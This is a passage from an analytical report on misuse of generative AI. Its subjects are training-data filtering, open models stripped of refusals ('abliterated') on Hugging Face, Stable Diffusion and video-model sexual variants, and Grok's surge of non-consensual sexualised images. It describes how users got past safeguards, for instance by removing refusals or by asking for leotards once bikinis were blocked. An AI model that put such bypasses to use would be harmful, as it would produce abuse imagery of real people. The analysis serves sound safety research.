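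Casper and colleagues cite this result as a case where filtering was ineffective. That is a reasonable conclusion about halving the biology data, which probably didn't work because the same facts appear in many documents. A model trained on half of them can still learn most of the facts. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where filtering worked, the strong filter deleted every document it flagged.

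The result is weaker evidence about the filter OpenAI took from GPT-4o, since the comparison concerned the reduction in biology data. It also wasn't a controlled experiment. The two models were similar in general ability, but some other difference between them could have hidden a modest effect. Wallace and colleagues inferred that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, because if leaving out half the biology data made little difference, restoring it shouldn't make much difference either.

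### Thousands of models without safeguards

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026), reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "uncensored", "heretic" or "abliterated", which means that someone has disabled the model's refusals. Some makers advertise these models for attacks. One uploader describes a modified version of GLM-5.3 as able to write ransomware, and another claims that a version refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for attacks in October but left others up.

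The count shows that models without safeguards are easy to find, but not how many different models there are, since uploaders often post one model in several sizes and formats. Uploaders also write the tags, and they may exaggerate what they have removed or leave the tag off. The 6,500 files could have many users or almost none.

Downloads are a closer measure of demand, but they don't measure misuse either. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b don't equal three million users. One company may download the model hundreds of times as it sets up new machines, and a researcher may download it for a single test. The count can also be too low, because people can copy a model from each other or use it through somebody else's service.

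People may have good reasons to want a model without refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, calls such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" but accepts that they help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk. None of them has data on who downloads the models. The number of downloads alone doesn't show how much crime results, since a million downloads would lead to 10,000 crimes if 1 percent of them each led to one, but to ten if one in 100,000 did.

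### Documented cases and the ones nobody sees

The best-documented misuse of language models involves closed ones. Anthropic has described how criminals used Claude to run much of an extortion campaign, and how spies used it in an espionage operation that the company called the first orchestrated by AI. In September 2026 the public learned that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. OpenAI has also published reports of criminals and state-linked groups using its models for phishing and hacking.

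Evidence of misuse is much stronger for open image models, which people have modified to make sexual abuse material, than for open language models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found criminals advertising AI hacking tools on the dark web but couldn't tell whether the tools used open models. They knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws.

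Developers' threat reports cover only their own services, so they don't show whether criminals prefer closed language models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers could run operations similar to those in the reports privately on a model as capable as GLM-5.2. The victim might never learn that AI was involved unless the police seized the attacker's computer or the attacker made a mistake.

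The number of published cases is the amount of misuse multiplied by the chance that each case becomes public with the model identified. In an invented example, people misuse a closed model 1,000 times in a year, and the company detects 200 of these cases and publishes 20. People misuse an open model 3,000 times in the same year, and investigators publish 10 cases that they trace to it. The closed model has twice as many published cases but a third as much misuse.

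But the same ten cases could have come from 500 misuses of the open model, if investigators had traced 2 percent of them. The closed model would then have more misuse as well as more published cases. Nobody knows the real detection rates. Even with perfect detection, the counts would be hard to compare, because the two kinds of model differ in ability and number of users.

The bias can also make open models look less safe. When someone removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, journalists can count it, but someone who finds a way past a closed model's safeguards may share it in a private chat, where nobody counts it. Comparing 6,500 modified open models with 20 published attacks on a closed one means comparing preparation for possible misuse with misuse itself.

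A fairer comparison would start with victims and trace each attack back to the model used, because a company whose files are stolen has the same reason to report the theft whichever model the thief used. Investigators would still have to identify the model, and a phishing email or piece of malicious code seldom contains enough evidence for that.

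## Sexual deepfakes: comparing image and video generators in actual use

Image generators leave more public evidence than language models do. People who fine-tune one often upload the result to a public website, labeled with the original model's name, so researchers can count how often people have adapted each model for sexual content.

The early releases differed in both filtering and openness. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model closed. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers sometimes got past its safeguards. This is weak evidence about the filter, because DALL-E 2 had several other safeguards. Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x both had open weights, but 1.x was trained on data with little filtering and 2.x on filtered data. Nobody could monitor the users of either version, so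 comparing the two comes closest to isolating the filter's effect.

### Counting variants on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and counted the results labelled with each generation of Stable Diffusion. They also counted the variants, or fine-tuned versions, tagged as adult. A later version of their paper adds SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the third.

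| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual content | 179,345+ | 128 | 300,000+ |
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants per other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 27,600 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 results for a search, so the true totals for 1.x and SDXL are higher. One picture can also match more than one term. The counts of variants are more reliable, and they show 199 times as many sexual variants of 1.x as of 2.x. That gap has two parts:

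37,075 / 186 ≈ 199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

There were 81 times as many non-sexual variants of 1.x as of 2.x, and 2.45 times as many sexual variants for each non-sexual one. Most of the gap therefore arises because people hardly adapted 2.x for anything. If they had adapted it for non-sexual purposes as often as 1.x, and the ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants had stayed at 0.20, there would have been about 15,000 sexual variants of 2.x. That is 59 percent fewer than 1.x had, a large reduction but far smaller than 199-fold.

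Version 2.x had 99.5 percent fewer sexual variants than 1.x, but it also had 98.8 percent fewer other variants. How much credit the filter deserves for the drop in sexual variants depends on whether it caused this general collapse in adoption. If it did, it also put off nearly everyone else, and few developers would want to reduce misuse by releasing a model that hardly anyone wants.

Timing may partly explain even the factor of 2.45. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined more than 40 million images on Civitai and found that the share classed as adult rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. The ratio of adult to non-adult images therefore rose nearly sixfold, from about 0.7 to 4. If people made most 2.x variants soon after 2.x was released but kept making 1.x variants for two years, 1.x would have a higher ratio even if the filter had made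 no difference. Timing could also explain why SDXL has a higher ratio than 1.x.

### Why people passed over version 2

Some users did leave 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned it for that reason. Another user complained about celebrities and artists as well as sexual content. A handful of posts can show that some users had this motive, but not how many.

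The filter also removed a lot of harmless pictures. It used a detector that scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe. The model card for 2.1, as reproduced by Microsoft, gives a cut-off of 0.1 and describes it as conservative. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Anyone who wanted ordinary portraits therefore had a reason to stay with 1.x. Staying for that reason would still be an effect of the filter, but it would result from the mistaken removal of harmless pictures rather than the removal of pornography.

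Version 2.1 came out within weeks. Its looser filter still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer other images, and the company said the new version was much better at generating people. Kamachee and colleagues include 2.1 in their count for 2.x, so users evidently did not return in large numbers. This is evidence against the shortage of people in the training data as the main cause, unless users had already gone back to 1.x after a bad first impression.

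The new text encoder is another possible explanation. The Decoder reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the encoder, not the filter, had made it harder to imitate particular artists. Fortune reported that he gave a similar explanation for celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* instead says that the company had removed celebrity images. If Mostaque was right, the encoder alone may have reduced deepfakes of famous people, because a model that doesn't connect a name with a face can't draw that person without further training.

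Version 1.x also had a head start, since hobbyists had already built tools and variants for it by November 2022. Those variants did not carry over to the new model. But they also didn't carry over to SDXL, which had a different structure and a main network three times as large, and people still went on to make tens of thousands of SDXL variants.

SDXL could settle whether the filter in 2.0 reduced sexual use, but no one outside Stability AI knows what was in SDXL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company went back to including sexual content after the complaints about 2.0. If so, sexual use fell when the filter was added and recovered when it was removed, which would be good evidence that the filter mattered. The SDXL technical report gives no details. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says that the company applies "robust filters" to remove unsafe images from the training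 data of every Stable Diffusion version it developed alone. If that includes SDXL, the generation with the highest ratio of sexual to other variants also had a filter, so the presence or absence of a filter can't explain the pattern. But SDXL's filter might have been much weaker than the one in 2.0, so the statement doesn't prove the inference wrong.

### Small differences in the laboratory, large ones in use

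The gap is far smaller when researchers give each version the same prompts. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, most of them sexual, and made ten images per prompt with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. An automatic checker flagged 20.9 percent of the images from version 1.5, 14.4 percent from 2.1 and 11.3 percent from SDXL.

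The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compares versions 1.4 and 2.0. On sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell only from 35 to 29 percent. On prompts that combined a nationality with the word "body", which had often produced nudity that users hadn't requested, it fell from 36 to 12 percent. The filter seems to have done more to prevent accidental nudity than to stop users who asked for it. However, one of the two classifiers behind these figures often flagged harmless pictures, so they may understate the improvement.

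These differences range from 1.2-fold to threefold, while the difference in sexual variants is 199-fold. Users' freedom to choose between models probably explains much of that gap. If one free model gives a usable result 20 percent of the time and another 14 percent, nearly everyone who wants that result will pick the first. A modest difference in ability can therefore produce a much larger difference in adoption, as long as both models are available.

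For the same reason, the 199-fold gap is a poor measure of how much misuse the filter prevented. People who passed over 2.x could keep using 1.x, and judging by the figures, most of them did. The filter's effect on misuse across all models, which is the effect that matters, may have been close to zero. A filter on 1.x might have prevented more misuse, because people would have had no comparable open model to use instead, but counting 2.x variants can't measure that.

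The models also rank differently in laboratory tests and on Civitai. SDXL produced the fewest flagged images in Wu and colleagues' test, yet on Civitai it has the most sexual variants relative to others. *Position* (2024), which describes SDXL's training data as cleaner, also found that SDXL produced fewer inappropriate images than version 1.5. The rankings probably differ because the tests used the models as released, while a variant's maker has trained it further. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that models from Civitai generated more harmful images than models from Hugging Face, which fits this explanation.

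The share of images flagged also doesn't measure whether they would pass for photographs. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human raters judged 30.9 percent of the harmful images from FLUX.1-dev to be clearly realistic, compared with 1.7 percent from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Two models could fail a safety test equally often, yet one could be much more useful to someone who wants to humiliate a real person.

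### Ten families of video generators

Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in general-purpose open video generators from 2024 or later with over 10,000 Hugging Face downloads in the month before October 8, 2025. These generators fell into ten families. The researchers counted Reddit search results for each family in three ordinary forums and three sexual ones, and counted ordinary and sexual variants on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. Each column of the table shows how one kind of result divides among the families.

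| Family | Reddit, ordinary | Reddit, sexual | Variants, ordinary | Variants, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| SeedVR2 | 4.7% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CogVideoX | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
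| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1% | 4.7% | no data | no data |
| Cosmos | 6.0% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers also counted finished videos on Civitai, where they had data for only four model families. Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94.1 percent of the sexual videos and 90.6 percent of the other videos.

They conclude that people use Wan 2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence is solid only for Wan 2.x, whose sexual share exceeds its ordinary share on all three measures. Each of the others does so on only one: Stable Video Diffusion on Reddit, LTX-Video among variants and HunyuanVideo among finished videos.

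Kamachee and colleagues express the imbalance as a model's sexual share divided by its ordinary share. For Wan 2.x's videos this comes to just 1.04, which looks trivial. But a model that already has 90.6 percent of the ordinary videos can't score above 1.10, because no share can exceed 100 percent. It is more informative to compare Wan 2.x with all its rivals combined. It had about 1.6 times as many sexual videos per ordinary video as they did:

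(94.1 / 5.9) / (90.6 / 9.4) ≈ 1.6

The same calculation gives about 2.3 for variants and 3.6 for Reddit, so people seem to favour Wan 2.x for sexual content. But much of its dominance on Civitai reflects its general popularity.

Search counts measure use only roughly, since a Reddit post asking how to install a model counts as much as a finished video. Some search terms are also ordinary words. "Mochi" is a Japanese rice cake, and Mochi 1's share of ordinary variants is suspiciously high compared with its share of ordinary Reddit results. If unrelated results inflated its share of variants, the other families' ordinary shares are too low and their imbalances are overstated. On Civitai, the researchers found sexual videos by searching for three explicit terms, so they missed any video without those words. The counts date from late 2025, and newer generators may have changed the ranking since.

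### Why the filter in Wan 2.x did not keep it out of the lead

Alibaba says it scored all of Wan's training data for adult content and filtered out inappropriate material. Wan 2.x is still the leading open generator of sexual video, so filtering alone probably does not explain why Stable Diffusion 2.x was little used for sexual images.

The filter may have been weak. Alibaba published one sentence about it, which gave neither the cut-off nor the amount removed, and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked. A company can truthfully say that it filters whether it deletes only the most explicit material or any image with a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe.

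The availability of other models may matter as much. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 appeared, people who disliked it could keep using 1.x, so they had little reason to train the new model on sexual content. They have more reason to do so when a filtered model is clearly better than its open rivals, and Civitai hosts thousands of small add-ons that adapt video generators, including for sexual content. If this explanation is right, a filter deters people most when they can use another model instead, which is also when it prevents the least misuse overall. It is based on only two models, so it remains a guess.

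The other nine families provide little evidence about the effect of filtering. The makers of CogVideoX told Kamachee and colleagues by email that they had filtered adult content to an unspecified extent, and its sexual share is below its ordinary share on every measure. That is consistent with filtering, but Cosmos and AnimateDiff-Lightning show the same pattern wherever there are data, and their developers report no filtering of adult content.

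### What the developers disclosed

The researchers went through the technical reports and licences of all ten families, looking for five kinds of precaution against non-consensual imagery.

| Precaution | Families for which developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering adult content from training data | 2 (Wan 2.x in one sentence, CogVideoX by email) |
| Suppressing the ability after training, or resisting tampering | 0 |
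| Testing for sexual content | 2 (Cosmos in its report, CogVideoX by email) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Forbidding non-consensual imagery in the licence | 5 |

No developer reported testing what its model could do after fine-tuning, although fine-tuned variants are a major source of the misuse. For LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1, the researchers found nothing in any category they checked. They wrote to all ten developers, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied.

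The researchers read only English documents, so they may have missed precautions reported in other languages, as well as any that developers didn't report. Licence terms were the most common precaution and probably the least useful, because nobody can enforce them on a model running on someone else's computer. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections forbidding such imagery, but the model has the largest share of the sexual results on Reddit.

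This lack of disclosure also makes it hard to test whether filtered video models attract less sexual use. Two families are known to be filtered, one near the top of the table and one near the bottom, but nobody outside the companies can classify the training data of the other eight.

### Adult content as a stand-in for deepfakes

All of these counts use sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual imagery. Kamachee and colleagues did not search for such imagery directly because of the legal and ethical risks, and because people mostly make and share it in private. They acknowledge that cartoon pornography could make the proxy unreliable, but saw no sign that any of the ten video families was skewed towards it.

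Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, provide a way to test the proxy. They examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer model family from Black Forest Labs, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They excluded variants with few downloads and judged by hand whether the maker of each remaining variant intended it to depict an identifiable person and whether its name advertised sexual content.

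| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Advertise sexual content | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Depict an identifiable person | 7.3% | 29% |
| Both | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Flux looks about 1.3 times as bad as Stable Diffusion when judged by sexual content alone, four times as bad when judged by deepfakes of any kind, and about 2.6 times as bad when judged by deepfakes that also advertise sexual content. Among the openly sexual variants, 31 percent of those for Stable Diffusion depict an identifiable person, compared with 63 percent of those for Flux, so the same number of sexual variants can represent twice as many potential victims for Flux as for Stable Diffusion.

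This comparison has its own weaknesses. A deepfake of a politician giving a speech isn't sexual, and many of the openly sexual deepfakes depict performers in adult films. Both sites restrict sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide what a variant is for, so names are an incomplete guide. Only one in 27 Stable Diffusion variants has a name that marks it as sexual, while about a third of the 1.x variants in Kamachee and colleagues' count have an adult tag.

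The stand-in is probably good enough to detect a 199-fold difference. But it can't support a ranking of models that differ by a factor of two or three, and most of the differences in the video comparison are that small.

Filtering adult images out of training data may be the wrong precaution against sexual deepfakes, because a convincing one also requires a good likeness and a realistic picture, which the filter doesn't address. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 variants on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons on the site aimed to depict a real person. Some of those people were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the deepfake variants the researchers labelled by hand, 96 percent depicted women. Flux improved the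 quality of open image generation and was cheap to adapt, which may have attracted deepfake makers more than anything about the sexual content of its training data.

Hawkins and colleagues did not separate the versions of Stable Diffusion, so their study can't show whether 2.x had fewer deepfakes as well as less sexual content. Civitai is now a poor source of evidence on video deepfakes because it banned models of real people before Kamachee and colleagues made their counts.

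### Reports from child-protection organisations

Thorn, an American nonprofit that tracks child sexual abuse material, reports in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) that variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of producing such material in dark-web communities two years after version 2.0 came out. Hobbyists had typically trained these variants further on adult pornography. Thorn considers 1.5 a particularly high risk because its training data combined sexual images of adults with ordinary pictures of children, and also contained some abuse material.

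These offenders passed over 2.x, as the Civitai users did, so the adult-content figures are a more believable guide to misuse. But Thorn doubts that cleaner data alone would have achieved much, since hobbyists, not the original developers, made the variants that offenders use. The history of 2.x is some evidence against this, because hobbyists could have trained it on pornography too, and few did. However, they already had 1.5, and more of them might have made the effort if every open model had been filtered.

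The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports a more dramatic rise for video, from 13 realistic AI-made abuse videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, an increase of 26,362 percent. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was tiny. Like the charity's image counts, the total depends partly on where analysts look, and it doesn't show which models were used. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, and the timing suggests that they contributed.

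Some offenders compare models by how little their developers censored them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) describes a dark-web forum user who was surprised by how uncensored one model was and expected fine-tuned versions to go further. The charity withheld the model's name. One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the original model's abilities matter even to people who intend to use modified versions.

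### What a better comparison would require

The cleanest design is to train the same image model with and without a filter. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They filtered pictures of children out of the training data, because a model that has learned about both children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models with a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They kept the text encoder fixed, which removes the largest uncertainty in the Stable Diffusion comparison.

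Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but a user was still likely to succeed within 12 attempts. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors missed 6 percent of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of the usual size. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the remaining protection and could restore a concept even after perfect filtering. The filter also made it harder to generate other pictures, such as those of a playground or a young woman. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

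That experiment measured ability, and no one could ethically measure real misuse by publishing an unfiltered version of the model to see what people did with it. Researchers could get closer by studying models that are already public. Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 share a text encoder and, apart from some extra training, differ mainly in how strictly their training data was filtered. Separate monthly counts of each model's variants would help show whether the filter's mistakes with images of people drove users away.

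To compare developers, researchers would need each company to publish its filter's cut-off and how much the filter removed. They would also have to compare models at the same age, for instance by taking each model's share of all the variants uploaded in the six months after its release. They should check a sample of search results by hand and count variants that depict real people separately from other sexual variants. To account for people switching between models, they would also need the total across all models before and after each release.

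## What deployers, hosting platforms and users change

The Stable Diffusion comparison is about what happens when a developer changes the training data. If misuse rises or falls sharply while the training stays the same, training can't explain the change. Something close to this happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in the winter of 2025–26.

### Fourteen times as many images from the same model

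People can reach Grok's image generator through xAI's own app and website, through a private chat on the social network X, or by writing to the @Grok account on X, which replies in public. X and xAI have the same owner. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how the product developed. The @Grok account began making images in March 2025 and editing people's photos about a month later. In July, xAI gave all three services a new model, Grok Imagine, which kept people's faces more recognisable after an edit. On December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

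On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The @Grok account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users were asking Grok to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis.

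Publicity seems to explain the rise better than the new button does. Musk has an enormous audience, and every public reply from @Grok showed other people what they could ask for. TechSpot points out that @Grok was also free, unlike the usual "undressing" apps. The button probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because it had already been there for about a week and it sent users to xAI's website, whereas these counts cover images posted by @Grok, which had been able to edit photos since the spring.

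There is no public evidence that the model itself changed between July and January. The commissioner's history lists no new image model after Grok Imagine. The company could have updated the model without announcing it, but that would be an odd explanation for a jump that began on the day of Musk's post.

Estimates of how many of the images were sexualised come from three sources. Conger and her colleagues, writing for the New York Times, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified a random sample of 20,000, from a total that Newswav puts at 4.6 million. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined one day's output, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The hourly figures in the first two rows of the table are averages over the whole period.

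| Estimate by | Period | Sexualised images | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | At least 1.8 million, women only | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | About 3 million | 11,400 |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | About 160,000 | 6,700 |

One peak figure, 7,751 in an hour, is in the same range. By Oh's count, the other leading websites for such images produced a combined 79 an hour. Indicator gives Oh's 6,700 as a daily total rather than an hourly one, almost certainly by mistake. Grok was posting about 20,000 images an hour on average, so a daily total of 6,700 would mean that little more than 1 percent were sexualised, and every other estimate is far higher.

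The estimates are similar in scale, but they count sexualised images rather than abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and no classifier can determine from a picture whether the person in it consented. Some people may have requested pictures of themselves, but they were probably a minority. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found, in a sample of 50,000 messages, that 97.5 percent of replies calling on Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure covers all requests, however, not only those for images.

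### Filters, payment and bans

Deployers usually screen requests with one classifier and check the generated text or image with another. Identity or payment checks connect an account to a real person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Deployers also monitor for patterns across many requests, since a request may look innocent until it is seen alongside fifty similar ones.

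Kamachee and colleagues describe how OpenAI had people verify an email address and state how they intended to use DALL-E 2. xAI also had safeguards before December. It told the commissioner that it filtered requests and images, checked against lists of known child abuse material, and prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. In its own risk assessment, xAI rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a "low" risk because of these safeguards.

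The companies blamed the failure on "adversarial users" who disguised their requests in innocent-looking words. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) disputes this and says that simple, direct requests worked. The most common words in Bouchaud's collection of requests included "remove", "bikini" and "clothing", which supports AI Forensics' account. Some users surely disguised their requests, but most seem not to have needed to. xAI's policy may have been as much at fault as the filter. A bikini isn't pornography, so a filter that enforced the policy perfectly could still allow a picture of a stranger stripped to her swimwear.

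On January 8, X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, and xAI began blocking requests to @Grok for sexualised deepfakes. The company says it extended the blocks to its other services on January 14. Lawmakers and victims called the payment rule "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*).

AI Forensics found that about half of the sampled images @Grok posted between December 25 and January 1 showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share had fallen below 10 percent. Subscribers made 22 percent of the images before the payment rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

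These two figures allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. If subscribers went on making images at their old rate and nobody new subscribed, the payment rule would have cut the number of images to 22 percent of its earlier level. If the share in minimal attire also fell from 50 to 10 percent, the number of such images fell to about 4 percent of what it had been:

0.22 × (10 / 50) ≈ 0.04

The true reduction could have been larger or smaller. Some people probably subscribed to continue, and the craze might have faded on its own after two weeks of terrible publicity. The payment rule is unlikely to explain the fall in the share, unless subscribers had always made different requests from other users. The new blocks are a more plausible explanation for that fall.

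X itself reported a much less impressive result, telling the commissioner in March that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner complained that X never gave the starting total. X had also begun searching harder for violations, so the actual number may have fallen by more than it reported.

Neither figure covers Grok's app and website. AI Forensics reported that people could still make sexualised images of individuals with Grok on January 20, and Conger and her colleagues wrote two days later that the new limits didn't extend to the app or website. These reports contradict xAI's account, unless the blocks existed there but didn't work. AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sex. Conversations on the app and website are private unless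 the user shares a link, so outsiders see an unrepresentative selection. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way of counting harmful deepfakes there. Nobody can therefore say how many people who stopped making these images in public carried on in private.

xAI had put the same model behind all three services. If retraining had removed the model's ability to make such pictures, the app and website should have lost it too, but both kept producing them. The measures that xAI and X described to the commissioner were filters, blocks, limits on unpaid accounts, suspensions and new guidance for staff, none of which involved retraining. So the deployer's measures most likely caused the fall on X.

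Users also soon find requests that blocks of this kind miss. After the changes, @Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule that covered every revealing garment would block more abuse but also more harmless requests, the same tradeoff that developers face with refusal training.

Deleting harmful images is a weaker remedy than preventing them. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that removals have to grow with the number of harmful images and don't prevent new ones. By early March, X had removed 126 posts in response to reports from Canadian users. Canada is a small part of X's audience and many victims never report anything, but removal at that pace seems unlikely to keep up with thousands of images an hour. The same essay criticises X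 for blocking some requests only in countries where the images are illegal. Someone in one country can make an image of a person in another, and it can circulate there within minutes.

### Civitai's ban and the models that moved

A platform that hosts models has less control than a deployer, because it can only refuse to distribute a model. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that in 2024 people used it to train 446,000 add-ons and download 600 million images and videos.

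In May 2025, under financial and legal pressure, Civitai banned models that depict real people. Mainstream payment companies had withdrawn from the site, which turned to cryptocurrency, and the Take It Down Act, a US federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, came into force that month. In a headline cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography.

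Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If the ban removed roughly the 34,439 variants that Hawkins and colleagues had found tagged "Celebrity", the re-uploads preserved about one in seven. This is only a rough guide, because the tag doesn't match the ban exactly and the most popular models were probably the most likely to survive. At least one other website archives Civitai's models specifically to keep copies that Civitai's moderators can't remove.

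The ban did even less to protect people who aren't famous. Since late 2022, hobbyists have been able to train an image model to reproduce someone's face from three to five photos. Someone who wants pictures of a classmate would not have found a ready-made model of her on Civitai even before the ban, and can still download a general model and train it on her face.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban reduced the number of deepfakes. The nearest evidence concerns MrDeepfakes, which hosted finished videos and was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. It closed on May 5, 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two other forums, which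 they call A and B to avoid advertising them.

To estimate how much deepfake activity each forum would have had if neither event had occurred, the researchers combined that forum's sections for other kinds of pornography, weighting them to best match the deepfake section's activity before April 28. This combination, called a synthetic control, served as the forecast for the following 23 weeks.

Activity rose above the forecast on all three sites. The deepfake section of Website A gained 737 posts a week and 111 newly active contributors, and posts tagged as AI-generated on Website B rose by 103 a week. 4chan's board for sexual requests gained about 3,300 posts a week. To test whether these gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for every comparison section as if it had been the one affected. The deepfake section ranked first each time. 4chan had only nine comparison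 sections, so ranking first there would happen by chance one time in ten. On Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law moved activity to other sites and did not reduce it. The claim that activity moved is less secure than the claim that it did not fall. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts, or roughly 130 a week over its seven years. Even if all its contributors had moved to Website A and kept up that pace, they would account for less than a fifth of the rise there. Something else must have been driving growth, and the obvious candidate is that AI image tools were getting better and more popular throughout 2025. The comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, so they couldn't capture that trend. Website A's numbers also began to climb in mid-March, well before either event. The researchers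 suggest that users were anticipating the law or reacting to new British rules, but a general boom in AI images would produce the same pattern.

If there was such a boom, the closure of MrDeepfakes, a leading site, may have kept the rise from being even steeper. But the study shows no visible decline on these forums after the site closed and a federal law passed, or in the four months after Civitai's ban.

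### Who makes the images

The number and kind of people who misuse a model depend heavily on how much effort misuse takes. MrDeepfakes, a specialist site, had 1,880 contributors, who posted an average of 26 times each. Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 Grok images, collected over eight days, came from about 8,500 people, an average of between two and three images each. The sample missed many images, so the real average was higher. Even if only half of those 8,500 people asked for something sexual, that is more than twice as many people in about a week as contributed to MrDeepfakes over years.

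Most of the requesters appear to have been men. Among those whose profile picture showed a face, software classified 83 percent as male, and a check of first names gave nearly the same result. Both methods are crude and covered less than a third of the accounts, although their agreement is somewhat reassuring.

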